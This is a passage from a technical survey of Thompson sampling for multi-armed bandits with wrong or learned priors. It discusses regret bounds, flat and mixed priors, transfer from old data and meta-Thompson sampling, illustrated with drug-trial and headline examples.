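Two learners' total rewards cannot differ by more than T in any case. The bound 2T²ε therefore says nothing once ε reaches 1/(2T).

| Rounds | Largest useful ε | Bound for ε = 0.001 | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 20 | 100 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 500 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 200,000 | 10,000 |

The learner with weight 0.001 on the good instance has ε = 0.099, which is about 20 times too large for the bound to apply at T = 100. The theorem is useful for short runs with a prior that is almost right, but for longer runs it requires a more accurate prior than most learners could have.

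A better proof could not remove the factor T². Simchowitz and colleagues showed that there are priors at distance ε for which a learner with the correct prior earns about T²ε/2 more than one with the wrong prior. Their result applies to long runs with many more arms than rounds and ε far below 1/T.

For example, suppose a bandit has a million ordinary arms, one of which always pays 1 while the rest always pay 0. Another arm, the signpost, pays a tiny fixed amount that reveals which arm pays 1. A learner whose prior P′ puts all its probability on such instances never plays the signpost, because the signpost is never the best arm. The learner tries the ordinary arms at random and has almost no chance of finding the one that pays 1 in 100 rounds.

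The true prior P also assigns probability 0.001 to an instance in which the signpost gives reward 1 and all other arms give 0. Thompson sampling with this prior plays the signpost with probability about 0.001 per round. In the ordinary instances, playing it reveals which arm is good, and the learner receives reward 1 in every remaining round. Over 100 rounds, this adds about 4.8 to its expected reward, close to T²ε/2 = 5. The extra instance hardly ever occurs, but including it in the prior helps because it makes the learner try an arm that is informative in all the other instances.

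Such examples are compatible with regret bounds of order √(KT), because √(KT) exceeds T when there are more arms than rounds, which makes those bounds vacuous. The factor of T² describes how fast the loss can grow as ε moves away from zero, but the loss never exceeds T.

Simchowitz and colleagues extend the theorem to algorithms whose choices change at most n times as much as their posteriors do. The bound becomes 2nT²ε. One such algorithm draws n vectors of mean rewards from the posterior and plays the arm with the highest mean in any of them. It is more optimistic than Thompson sampling but can be n times as sensitive to the prior.

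Greedy play has no such limit. In the new drug example, a greedy learner tries arm 2 only if its prior weight on "good" is above 1/3. Suppose the true weight is just above 1/3 and the learner's weight is just below. The learner never tries arm 2, and over a long run it loses about 0.1 per round compared with a greedy learner that has the correct prior, however small ε is. Thompson sampling avoids this abrupt change in behavior because its probability of playing an arm changes gradually with the posterior.

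### The regret a learner expects and the regret it gets

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, bound the regret itself, without a comparison to a learner that knows P. Their learner is a sequence model, which predicts an arm's next reward from its earlier ones. It simulates the missing rewards of all arms and plays the arm that does best in the simulation. Its excess prediction error on past data limits how much regret its mistakes can add. A Bayesian learner with a wrong prior is a special case. For K independent arms whose means all have the same prior, its Bayesian regret is at most

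√(KT·ln K/2) + T·√(K·D/2),

where D is the KL divergence from the true prior of one arm's mean to the learner's prior. With independent arms, K·D is the divergence between the priors for the whole mean reward vector, KL(P‖P′).

The idea is to evaluate the same learner on two populations. If the instances came from P′, the learner's prior would be correct and the usual bound would apply, which gives the first term. The instances actually come from P. Regret on any instance lies between 0 and T, so replacing P′ with P can change the average by at most T times the total variation distance:

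Bayesian regret under P ≤ Bayesian regret under P′ + Tε.

Pinsker's inequality says that ε is at most √(KL(P‖P′)/2), which gives the second term.

In the new drug example, the learner with weight 0.001 is almost certain that arm 1 is better, so its expected regret under its own prior is at most 0.06 over 100 rounds. No instance has a regret above 40, so the change of population adds at most 40·0.099 = 3.96. The learner's actual Bayesian regret is therefore at most 4.02, and it is at least 3.8 because the good instance has probability 0.1 and a regret of at least 38. The five-play trial of arm 2, which ignores the prior, has a Bayesian regret of 1.7.

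The KL version of the bound is much looser here. KL(P‖P′) is 0.367, which makes the second term 43. This bound also becomes infinite if the learner's prior gives zero weight to an instance that P can produce, while Tε stays finite.

A loss of Tε is consistent with the example in which a wrong prior loses T²ε/2. The first figure limits the error in the learner's prediction of its own regret, while the second is how much less it earns than it would with the correct prior. In the signpost example, the learner expects to find nothing and to have a regret of almost 100, and this is what happens. A learner can therefore simulate its own regret under P′ and trust the result to within Tε, but the simulation doesn't show how much better it could do with a correct prior.

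### A penalty that need not fade

The second term in Cai and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to T, so the penalty per round stays the same however long the run lasts. They say this happens because, unlike in ordinary statistics, a learner gets no data on arms it has ruled out.

They show that this effect is real with an example in which regret per round stays constant although the priors' divergence grows only like log T. A two-arm version has a safe arm with known mean 1/2 and a risky arm with mean 1 or 0. Under P, the risky arm has mean 1 with probability 1/2, but the learner's prior gives this case probability only 1/T². The learner then tries the risky arm with probability 1/T² per round, so the chance that it ever does so in T rounds is at most 1/T. In almost every run where the risky arm has mean 1, the learner loses 1/2 in each round. Its regret per round, averaged over P, is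 therefore close to 1/4 at every horizon.

In this example, KL(P‖P′) is about ln T − ln 2, so the learner's prior gets worse as T grows. At T = 100 the divergence is 3.9 and the bound's penalty is 1.4 per round, which is more than any learner can lose. The example therefore doesn't show that a small, fixed divergence causes a lasting loss.

If the divergence stays at a fixed value D, the regret per round does fade, though very slowly. Under P′, the average regret per round is at most √(2K/T). An inequality by Donsker and Varadhan converts this into a bound under P:

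regret per round ≤ 2(D + ln 2) / ln(T/(2K)), for T > 2K.

The risky arm example shows that the loss can shrink this slowly. If the arm is good with probability D/(2 ln T) under P instead of 1/2, and the learner's prior weight on it being good stays at 1/T², then the divergence is at most D and the regret per round is about D/(4 ln T). Increasing T from 10,000 to 100 million only halves the regret per round.

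### Which errors a long run corrects

The three results differ in which instances they consider and in what they limit.

| Result | Instances | Limit on | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Li | One, with prior weight p | Regret in that instance | Order √(T/p), or √((1−p)T) for p near 1 |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Average over P | Loss compared with the correct prior | 2T²ε |
| Cai and colleagues | Average over P | Regret itself | √(KT·ln K/2) + T·√(KL(P‖P′)/2) |

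When the learner's prior is correct, an instance with weight p and regret √(T/p) adds only √(pT) to the Bayesian regret, because instances with high regret are rare. When the prior is wrong, a common instance can also have high regret. If an instance has a true probability of 0.1 and the learner gives it 0.001, Liu and Li's √(T/p) rate is ten times what it would be with the correct weight.

Whether a longer run helps depends on what stays fixed as T grows. In the new drug example, the weight of 0.001 causes most of its harm in the first few thousand rounds. The table includes only the regret before the first play of arm 2 in the good instance.

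| Rounds | Chance that arm 2 is never tried | Regret before the first try | Share of the largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 38 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 253 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 400 | 10% |
| 100,000 | Practically 0 | 400 | 1% |

With this prior, the learner eventually tries arm 2 and collects the evidence it needs. Later waits add to the regret, but the total grows much more slowly than T. If the learner instead gave the good instance a weight of 1/T, its regret would be about 63 per cent of the maximum at every horizon.

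Cai and colleagues explain that worst-case results on wrong priors seem to conflict with the usual guarantees for Thompson sampling because those guarantees fix the instance and let T grow. In the worst case, the hardest instance changes with T, as in the comparison of the log T and √(KT) rates, and here its prior weight can shrink as T grows. Their example is a prior weight of p = 1/T³, for which Liu and Li's rate √(T/p) would be T². But regret cannot exceed T, so that rate is uninformative once p falls below 1/T.

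For a publisher or a clinic, the number of rounds, T, is usually given. The prior's weight on the true instance is dangerously small if it is around 1/T or less and the arm that the prior favours reveals nothing about the others. A weight of 0.001 affects only the early part of a 10,000-round run, but almost all of a 100-round run. A longer run doesn't help if the truth lies outside the prior's support and the data favour a false instance with a different best arm.

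### Six Gaussian arms and ten rounds

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested a wrong prior in short simulations, with six arms, ten rounds per run and Gaussian rewards with variance 1. Under the true prior, arm 1 has an expected mean of 0.5, arm 4 has 0.1 and the others have 0. Each mean has variance 1. The means of the first three arms have pairwise correlations of 0.9, as do those of the last three, and the two groups are independent. The misspecified learner assumes that all six means are independent, each with expected value 0 and variance 1.

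Thompson sampling earned more per run on average with the correct prior than with the misspecified one. Part of the gap arises in round one, when the misspecified learner picks each arm with probability 1/6 and earns 0.1 on average, while playing arm 1 would earn 0.5 on average. After that, the correct learner also uses the correlations between arms. If arm 1 gives a reward that is 1 higher than expected, the correct learner raises its estimate by 0.5 for arm 1 and by 0.45 for arms 2 and 3. The misspecified learner changes only its estimate for arm 1, so it has to play arms 2 and 3 to learn about them, and it has only ten rounds.

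The sensitivity theorem cannot predict the size of this loss. The means of arms 2 and 3 lie within 0.8 of each other with probability 0.93 under the true prior and 0.43 under the learner's prior, so ε is at least 0.5, ten times the useful limit for T = 10. The theorem's version for Gaussian priors allows a loss of almost 1,800, whereas always playing arm 1 earns 5 on average. The comparison changes both the expected means and the correlations, so it doesn't show how much each error contributes.

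## Flat, wide and mixed priors as protection

A company that trusts no particular prior can still use Thompson sampling. It can choose a prior because it leads to low regret, without believing that instances are drawn from it. A publisher might put a uniform prior on every headline's click rate, even though hardly any headline gets a click from half its readers. The average regret over instances drawn from such a prior is of little interest, so the guarantees that matter are those for each fixed instance.

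### Uniform priors on a fixed instance

Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, study Bernoulli arms with a uniform prior on each mean. They call the prior "assumed" and analyse an instance that is fixed and unknown. For every ε between 0 and 1, regret is at most

(1 + ε)·Σ Δ(a)·ln T / kl(μ(a), μ*), summed over the inferior arms,

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior thus attains the Lai–Robbins constant on every instance. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, had proved this shortly before, which settled a question that had been open since Thompson's paper of 1933.

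Agrawal and Goyal also proved that worst-case regret is of order at most √(KT·ln T). Earlier analyses of Thompson sampling had implied nothing better than T^(2/3). The bound follows from a limit of order ln T/Δ² on the number of times an arm with gap Δ is played, by balancing small gaps against large ones as in the analysis of learners without a prior. *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (2021) proves the same rate for a learner that updates its posterior in only about K·log T batches.

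### Recovering from a bad start

The hard part of these proofs is showing that the learner keeps returning to the best arm after unlucky early rewards. Suppose there are two arms and arm 1 is better. Let y be a threshold between the two means, and let p be the probability that the posterior draw for arm 1 exceeds y. When the draw for arm 2 is below y, the learner plays arm 1 with probability at least p. Only new rewards from arm 1 can change p, so p stays the same between one play of arm 1 and the next. During that time, the learner plays arm 2 with a draw below y at most (1 − p)/p times on average.

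A bad start lowers p, the probability that arm 1's draw exceeds y. If arm 1 fails on each of its first j plays, its posterior is Beta(1, j+1), and p is (1 − y)^(j+1). With y = 0.5, each further failure doubles the expected wait for the next play. But if arm 1's mean is 0.9, each further failure also makes such a start ten times less likely, so the long waits add little to the average. Agrawal and Goyal proved that the average of (1 − p)/p falls exponentially with the number of plays of arm 1. The learner also plays arm 2 when arm 2's draw exceeds y, and these plays account for the log T term.

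### What a flat prior gives up

A flat prior leaves out what the learner knows. In the new drug example, suppose arm 1's mean is known to be 0.5, but the learner puts a uniform prior on arm 2's mean instead of allowing only 0.9 and 0.3. It then tries arm 2 with probability 1/2 in round one. If the good instance holds, its average regret is only about 1.1, however long the run. With the correct prior weight of 0.1, the learner loses 3.6 before it first tries arm 2, and its regret keeps growing with log T.

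In the bad instance, the flat prior does worse. A learner that allows only two means for arm 2 has to rule out 0.9, and each play of arm 2 adds kl(0.3, 0.9) = 1.03 of evidence against it on average. With a flat prior, the learner also has to rule out means just above 0.5, and the evidence against those is only kl(0.3, 0.5) = 0.082 per play, so in the long run it plays arm 2 about 12.5 times as often. If one drug in ten is good, the flat prior's average regret eventually grows as 2.2·ln T, compared with 0.52·ln T for the correct prior.

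When a correct prior keeps regret bounded, regret under a uniform prior still grows with log T. Bubeck and Liu analysed one such case, in which the mean rewards are known but not which arm has which mean.

A flat prior also works poorly when there are many arms and few rounds. Suppose a typical headline gets clicks from 2 per cent of readers. A uniform prior starts every headline at an expected click rate of 50 per cent, and after 50 readers and one click the expected rate is still 3.8 per cent. A publisher with 100 new headlines could therefore need thousands of readers to bring these estimates down.

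### Standard priors that fail

Statisticians have several standard priors that are meant to express ignorance, and these can lead to very different regret. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, study Gaussian rewards when the learner knows neither the mean nor the variance σ² of each arm. They consider priors that are flat in the mean and whose density in σ² is proportional to

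(σ²)^(−1−α).

The prior with α = −1 is uniform in the variance, and the one with α = −1/2 is uniform in the standard deviation. The reference prior has α = 0, and the Jeffreys prior has α = 1/2. None of these densities has a finite integral, so a bandit instance cannot be drawn from them, and the learner has to play each arm a few times before it has a proper posterior.

Honda and Takemura proved that every α below 0 gives the lowest possible constant for the log T term of the regret on every instance with a unique best arm. The reference prior and the Jeffreys prior do not have this property, and with the Jeffreys prior, regret can grow as a power of T.

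The reason is that the better arm's first rewards may, by chance, be both low and close together, so that the learner underestimates the variance and becomes too certain that the arm is bad. The table shows how often the learner returns to this arm after five rewards with an average 0.5 below the other arm's known mean and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Prior | α | Chance of playing the better arm, per round |
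|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the variance | −1 | 1 in 103 |
| Uniform in the standard deviation | −1/2 | 1 in 620 |
| Reference | 0 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 1 in 20,000 |

After n plays, the posterior for an arm's mean is a t-distribution with n + 2α − 1 degrees of freedom. A lower α gives this distribution heavier tails, so the learner returns sooner to an arm that looks bad.

Such starts are rare, and regret depends on whether the waits grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Let S be the sum of the squared deviations of the first n rewards from their average. For small S, the wait is proportional to S^(−(n−1)/2−α), and the probability density of S is proportional to S^((n−3)/2). Their product is S^(−1−α) for every n, and its integral down to zero is finite only if α < 0. If the waits are cut off at T, the integral gives a term that grows with log T when α = 0 and as a power of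 T when α > 0. With the Jeffreys prior and two initial plays, the lower bound in Honda and Takemura's proof grows as √T. A few more initial plays would lower the exponent but leave it above zero.

The Jeffreys prior's high expected regret comes from enormous losses in very few runs. It works well in most runs, and Honda and Takemura do not conclude that it is bad in general. It is also safe for Bernoulli rewards, where an arm has no separate variance to underestimate. But a prior that textbooks describe as uninformative is not necessarily safe for someone who wants low expected regret.

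### Widening the posterior

The learner can also widen the posterior directly, by multiplying its standard deviation by a constant before each draw. Suppose the best arm's posterior mean is three posterior standard deviations below the known mean of a worse arm. With a Gaussian posterior, a draw for the best arm exceeds the worse arm's mean with probability 0.00135, so the learner waits about 740 rounds on average before playing the best arm again. If it doubles the standard deviation, the gap becomes 1.5 standard deviations and the average wait falls to about 15 rounds.

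But the learner then needs four times as many plays of an inferior arm before its posterior is narrow enough to rule that arm out, so the log T part of the regret is about four times as large. With a low α in Honda and Takemura's priors, the posterior is wider mainly during the first few plays, when an underestimated variance does the most harm. A constant multiplier widens the posterior for the whole run, which can make the learner explore too much, as in the simulation by Phan and colleagues.

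### Mixing in a second prior

A learner that has some confidence in its prior can keep most of it and give a small share of the weight to a flatter one. In the new drug example, let the original prior give the good instance a weight of 0.001. If the learner gives 5 per cent of the total weight to an even split between the two instances, the new weight is

0.95·0.001 + 0.05·0.5 = 0.026.

The chance of never trying arm 2 in 100 rounds falls from 0.999^100 ≈ 0.90 to 0.974^100 ≈ 0.07. If every play of arm 2 succeeds, the learner plays arm 1 about 56 times before it settles on arm 2, compared with 1,500 times under the original prior.

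This protection adds regret when the original prior was right. In the bad instance, the odds of "good" stay the same on average, because a success triples them with probability 0.3 and a failure divides them by 7 with probability 0.7. The average weight of "good" therefore never exceeds its starting value. Over 100 rounds, the learner plays arm 2 at most 0.1 times on average with the original prior and at most 2.6 times with the mixture. The table gives the approximate regret over 100 rounds, accounting for what the learner finds out from playing arm 2.

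| Prior | Regret, good instance | Regret, bad instance | Average if 0.1% of drugs are good | Average if 10% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 4.0 |
| Mixed | 26 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 2.9 |

When the original prior is right, mixing raises the average regret sixfold, but the increase is only 0.3. When 10 per cent of drugs are good, mixing lowers the average regret by 1.1. The mixture is better if more than about 2 per cent of drugs are good. It is still a poor prior for a population with 10 per cent good drugs, since the five-play trial has an average regret of 1.7 there.

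For two instances, Liu and Li's rates show the same asymmetry. Mixing at 5 per cent keeps at least 95 per cent of every original weight, so it raises the rate √(T/p) by at most 3 per cent. But if the learner was almost certain and right, with an original weight of 0.999 on the truth, mixing makes the rate √((1−p)T) five times as large.

Mixing in an even split between 0.3 and 0.9 does not help if the true mean is 0.6, because the mixture still puts all its weight on 0.3 and 0.9. The second prior has to include other means. Suppose the learner gives 95 per cent of the weight to the original two-point prior for arm 2, with weight 0.1 on "good", and 5 per cent to a uniform density. It updates each part separately and shifts weight towards the part that predicted the rewards better. After 60 successes in 100 plays of arm 2, the odds are about 1.6 million to 1 in favour of the uniform part.

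### Wrong priors in recent simulations

The √(T/p) and T²ε bounds describe the hardest problems, in which a wrong prior keeps the learner from collecting the data that would correct it. Three studies from 2026 tested wrong priors or misleading past data. Their results differ mainly because such errors can keep the learner from collecting corrective data in only some of the designs.

*A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (Li, Rafferty and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior over the arms' means to plan an experiment in which the learner follows Thompson sampling but picks an arm at random with probability ε. The researchers use the prior to choose ε and the number of participants so that a significance test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference. They score each design by its average reward minus 0.1·ln T, which penalises long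 experiments.

To test robustness, Li and colleagues planned with a Beta(3.2, 5.9) prior, with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.15. They then drew the arms' means from priors with other locations and, for each location, compared the score with that of the best ε.

| True prior mean | Score lost by planning with mean 0.35 | Score lost by choosing ε at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.083 |
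| 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| 0.35 | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| 0.45 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.019 |

The largest loss, 0.047, occurs when the true means are much lower than planned, and is equivalent to making the experiment 60 per cent longer with the same average reward. Li and colleagues also varied the true standard deviation from 0.09 to 0.21, and the loss was largest at 0.09. Errors in the other direction hardly mattered.

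These losses are small partly because the wrong prior affects only ε and the length of the experiment. The Thompson sampling part always starts from a uniform prior on each arm, so the planning error can't make the learner nearly certain that a good arm is bad. The results therefore show that the plan is robust, but they do not test Thompson sampling with a misspecified prior.

Cohen, He and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games*, gave the learner itself wrong priors, though their problem is not a standard bandit. Each of ten players steers a moving point in the plane and is penalized for being away from a preferred position. All the points drift according to the same unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Each player starts with a Gaussian prior on the matrix, observes its own point, and at intervals draws a new matrix from its posterior for planning.

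The true matrix had −0.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues set the prior mean to the true matrix, to 0 in every entry, or to 0.3 in every entry, with a prior standard deviation of 0.1. For the diagonal entries, a prior mean of 0.3 is wrong by eight standard deviations. The regret curves for the three prior means were nearly identical. They also stayed similar when the prior standard deviation was 0.3 or 1, when the entries were correlated, and when exponential, beta or t-distributions replaced the Gaussian prior. Heavy-tailed or asymmetric priors only made the early part of the runs more variable.

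In this problem, the unknown matrix affects the point's movement at every moment, whatever the player does. So even if the prior is very wrong, the player soon sees data that contradict it. But in the new drug example, a player can avoid such data by staying with arm 1.

A third study shows what happens when misleading information does keep the learner away from the best arm. Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies*, replace the prior with rewards from an earlier, similar problem. For example, a farmer might use yields from one field to choose a fertiliser for another. The learner assumes that no arm's mean has risen by more than a tolerance L since the earlier problem. For each arm, it computes the highest mean compatible with both the new rewards and the old ones shifted up by L, then plays the arm with the highest such value.

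In the simulation, four arms have means 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35. The learner starts with 500 old rewards per arm, uses L = 0.05 and plays 100,000 rounds. Prevost and colleagues fix the old-data means of the three worse arms at 0.51, 0.47 and 0.37, and vary only the old-data mean of the best arm.

| Old mean of the best arm | Old mean plus L | Result over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63 | Regret well below that of a learner without old data |
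| 0.49 | 0.54 | Regret still below that of a learner without old data |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | The learner plays arm 2 in almost every round |

In the last case, the learner loses about 0.1 per round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. It fails because the best arm's old mean plus the tolerance is below arm 2's true mean. A reversed order of the top two arms in the old data is not enough to cause this failure. The order is also reversed when the best arm's old mean is 0.49, since arm 2's old mean is 0.51. But adding the tolerance to 0.49 gives 0.54, which is not below arm 2's true mean, so the learner still tries the best arm once it knows how good arm 2 is.

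With an old mean of 0.40, 500 old rewards are enough to make the learner underplay the best arm for the whole run. By a rough calculation, the highest mean the learner considers compatible with the data only just reaches 0.50 by the last round. This value rises slowly with log t, so Prevost and colleagues say, without proof, that the usual log T rate returns in the long run if the amount of old data stays bounded. But the delay grows exponentially with the number of old rewards, and doubling that number would roughly square the delay.

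The damage was much smaller when the old data came from a bandit algorithm that had played 2,000 rounds of the earlier problem. The algorithm had rarely played the best arm because it looked bad at the time, so the new learner had few misleading rewards to overcome. Accurate old data collected this way was also less useful, because it contained little information about the arms that the new learner most needed to rule out.

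With errors in the other direction, regret still grows at the log T rate. If every arm was better in the earlier problem, the learner can set the tolerance to zero and keep its guarantee. But the learner has to know how far the means might have risen. Prevost and colleagues proved that if a learner's regret grows more slowly than any power of T, however much the problem has changed, the learner cannot use old data to improve on the Lai–Robbins rate.

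## Estimating the prior from related problems

A learner can safely use old rewards from one related problem only if it knows how much the two problems can differ. It can learn this from many earlier problems, but not from one. For example, a company that has tested hundreds of drugs can see in its records how much the drugs vary. In the population reading, the company can estimate the prior P from past tests and check it against new ones.

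### Tasks from one population

In the usual model, an unknown distribution P stays the same across a series of problems, called tasks. Each task begins with a fresh draw of the mean-reward vector μ from P, and the learner then plays T rounds with that μ. The learner never observes P or any μ directly, so after m tasks it has to infer P from the rewards in its m histories, which vary both because the tasks differ and because rewards within a task are noisy.

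The simplest case is when the support of the prior is known. Suppose the company knows that every new drug succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.3, but not what share q of the drugs are good. The first patient to receive a drug then recovers with probability 0.3 + 0.6q. If the company gives 100 drugs to one patient each and 36 recover, the estimate of q is (0.36 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.1. Its standard error is 0.08, so a true share of 0.2 is also plausible. If the company treated enough patients with each drug to be sure which ones are good, the standard error would fall to 0.03. Reducing it further would require more drugs.

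### Why an arm needs two plays per task

If the learner doesn't know the support, one play per task is not enough. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. Both have an even chance of heads on the first toss, so it takes at least two tosses to tell them apart. Only the fair coin can land differently on the second toss. In the same way, if each drug has only one patient, a population in which every drug works for half of all patients looks just like one in which half of the drugs always work and the rest never do.

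Two plays separate the spread of the means from the noise. Given μ, the two rewards are independent, so both plays of arm a succeed with probability μ(a)². Averaging over tasks gives

Pr(both succeed) − Pr(success)² = variance of μ(a) across tasks.

For a Beta(α, β) prior, the mean and the variance determine both parameters. If x is the observed share of successes and v is the estimated variance, then

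α + β = x(1 − x)/v − 1 and α = x·(α + β).

Simchowitz and colleagues use this approach, known as the method of moments. The table shows the expected number of tasks out of 1,000 with each result, for four populations with the same average success rate.

| Population of arm means | One play succeeds | Two plays both succeed | Five plays all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(36, 64) | 360 | 132 | 7 |
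| Beta(3.6, 6.4) | 360 | 151 | 19 |
| Beta(2.2, 3.91) | 360 | 162 | 29 |
| 0.9 for one drug in ten, otherwise 0.3 | 360 | 162 | 61 |

With two plays per task, the company can tell the three Beta priors apart, but it cannot tell Beta(2.2, 3.91) from the drug population, which has the same mean and variance. The method of moments would therefore fit this Beta prior to the drugs. Under the fitted prior, a new drug beats the established treatment's success rate of 0.5 in 23 per cent of tasks, while the true figure is 10 per cent. More tasks would not correct this error, because no Beta distribution has the right shape. With five plays per task, the company could detect the error from the number of drugs that succeed on all five.

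The variance is also harder to estimate than the mean. With two plays in each of 100 tasks, the standard error of v is about 0.023, slightly more than the variance of Beta(3.6, 6.4). The estimate can be negative, in which case no Beta prior fits.

### How many tasks the estimate takes

In Simchowitz and colleagues' procedure for Beta priors, the learner reserves the opening rounds of each task for estimation. It plays arm 1 at least twice at the start of each of the first m/K tasks, arm 2 in the next m/K tasks, and so on. They proved that the estimated prior is within total variation distance ε of P, with high probability, after a number of tasks of order

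K²/ε²,

apart from a logarithm and a constant that depends on P. One factor of K arises because each task provides data on only one arm. The other arises because errors accumulate across arms. To keep the whole prior within ε, each arm's prior has to be accurate to about ε/√K, which takes about K/ε² tasks per arm.

For Gaussian priors that may correlate the arms, the order rises to K⁴/ε². The learner picks an arm at random in each of the first two rounds and multiplies the two rewards. Since the noise is independent between rounds, the product for arms a and b has expected value E[μ(a)·μ(b)], which gives the covariance once the means are known. With six arms, any given pair of different arms comes up in only one task in 18. If the learner already knows the covariances, the order is K² again.

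The sensitivity theorem limits the loss from a prior error of ε to 2T²ε, so it guarantees a loss of at most 1 per ten-round task only if ε is at most 0.005. With six Bernoulli arms, estimating the prior that accurately takes K²/ε² = 1.44 million tasks, before constants and logarithms. Doubling the length of the tasks multiplies this number by 16.

Far fewer tasks were enough in the simulation with six Gaussian arms and ten rounds. After estimating the prior's means and covariances from 5,000 tasks, a learner did about as well as one with the correct prior. A learner that estimated only the means and treated the arms as independent soon overtook the one with the fixed wrong prior, but then levelled off far below the learner that also estimated the covariances. Its estimated means correctly rank arm 1 highest from the start of a task, but it ignores the correlations between arms, as the learner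 with the wrong prior does.

The simulation somewhat favors both learners that estimate the prior, because the curves use the estimation-phase length that worked best at each point, and the comparison after 5,000 tasks ignores the reward lost during estimation.

### Meta-Thompson sampling

Ordinary play also produces data about P, so a learner doesn't have to set rounds aside for estimation. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a learner that keeps a probability distribution over possible priors. At the start of each task, it draws one prior from this distribution and runs Thompson sampling with that prior for all T rounds. It then uses the task's history to update the distribution over priors by Bayes' rule.

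Suppose the drug company starts with two candidate priors, which it considers equally likely. Under one, 10 per cent of new drugs are good, and under the other, 50 per cent. In the first round, the learner plays arm 2 with probability 0.3, the average of 0.1 and 0.5. After the task, the update multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of the observed rewards under that candidate. Four successes and a failure on arm 2 are about three times as likely under the 50 per cent prior, so its odds rise to about 3 to 1. A single task can raise the odds to at most 5 to 1, and only if it lasts until the drug is certainly good. A task in which the learner never plays arm 2 leaves the odds unchanged.

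Long tasks add little for Gaussian arms too. Let an arm's mean vary between tasks with variance σ₀², and let the reward noise have variance σ². The average of n rewards from one task then estimates the arm's prior mean with variance

σ₀² + σ²/n.

If σ₀² is 0.25 and σ² is 1, this variance is 1.25 after one play and never falls below 0.25, however many plays follow. Five tasks with one play each therefore give as much information about the prior mean as a single task with unlimited plays.

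Kveton and colleagues bounded the regret for Gaussian arms. As Li, Liang and Xie (2024), in *Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis*, summarise it, the total over m tasks is of order

m·√(T log T) + √m·T²·√(log T).

The first term is the regret with the correct prior, and the second is the added regret from having to learn the prior. Ignoring the logarithm, the second term is about T²/√m per task, so it falls below √T only after about T³ tasks, which is 1,000 tasks for T = 10 and a million for T = 100. The proof is conservative because it uses only one play of each arm per task. In simulations, the learner adapted quickly, and its regret was comparable to that of Thompson sampling with the true prior.

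Meta-Thompson sampling still needs a correct prior, now over P rather than over the mean rewards. The theory assumes that the learner knows the distribution from which P is drawn and, in the Gaussian case, how much the arms' means vary between tasks. An error in these assumptions matters less than an error in P, because every task in which the learner plays an arm provides evidence about that arm's prior. But if the learner initially gives the true P no weight, it cannot learn P from any number of tasks.

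Li and colleagues adapt the method to linear bandits, but their learner uses its current best estimate of the prior mean instead of drawing one at random. They give a bound of order (m + log m)·√(T log T) and say that the extra regret from learning the prior grows more slowly than m. However, the full version of their bound includes a learning term proportional to m, so it doesn't show that regret per task approaches that of a learner with the correct prior. They also assume in their proof that every sequence of plays gives information about all the unknown weights. An ordinary K-armed bandit violates this assumption, because a learner that keeps playing arm 1 learns nothing about arm 2.

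Another successor, Jiang's *Empirical Bayesian Multi-Bandit Learning* (2025), estimates more of the prior from the data, including its covariance matrix. The six-arm simulation showed why the covariance matters. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) extends learned priors to problems in which each choice also affects the situation the learner faces next.

### When the arms are the population

A learner with only one problem can still estimate a prior if the problem has many similar arms. Zhu and Kveton (2022), in *Random Effect Bandits*, assume that the arms' means are independent draws from one unknown distribution with variance σ₀². They estimate each arm's mean as

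w·(average reward of the arm) + (1 − w)·(estimated mean of all arms), with w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²/n).

A publisher with 100 new headlines could use this instead of a uniform prior. Suppose click rates have a mean of 2 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If a headline gets three clicks from its first 50 readers, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 2.8 per cent, compared with a raw average of 6 per cent and an estimate of 7.7 per cent under a uniform prior. The high raw average is probably luck, because most other headlines have much lower click rates.

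Zhu and Kveton use these estimates in a UCB algorithm. For Gaussian arms, not knowing the common mean multiplies the quantity under the square root in the main term of their regret bound by

1 + σ²/(K·σ₀²).

With ten arms, σ² = 1 and σ₀² = 0.25, this raises the term by 18 per cent, and the increase shrinks with more arms. The theorem assumes known variances. In experiments that included movie recommendations, the algorithm matched or beat Thompson sampling while using less prior knowledge.

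### Priors fixed by training

A neural network can also acquire a prior from its training data. Developers train a prior-data fitted network on synthetic data sets from a broad distribution Π, and the network learns to predict the next outcome from earlier ones. Its predictions approximate those of a Bayesian with prior Π, so training fixes its prior before the network is used on a real problem.

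*PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network for Thompson sampling in contextual bandits. As with the two coins, a prediction of the next reward doesn't separate noise from uncertainty about the mean, so the method compares the network's predictions after the first 2, 4, 8 and so on observations. If the predictions still change a lot, the mean is still uncertain. The algorithm turns these changes into a variance and draws each arm's mean from a Gaussian with that variance. A version that drew the next reward instead of the mean did much worse.

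Tan and colleagues split the Bayesian regret into two parts:

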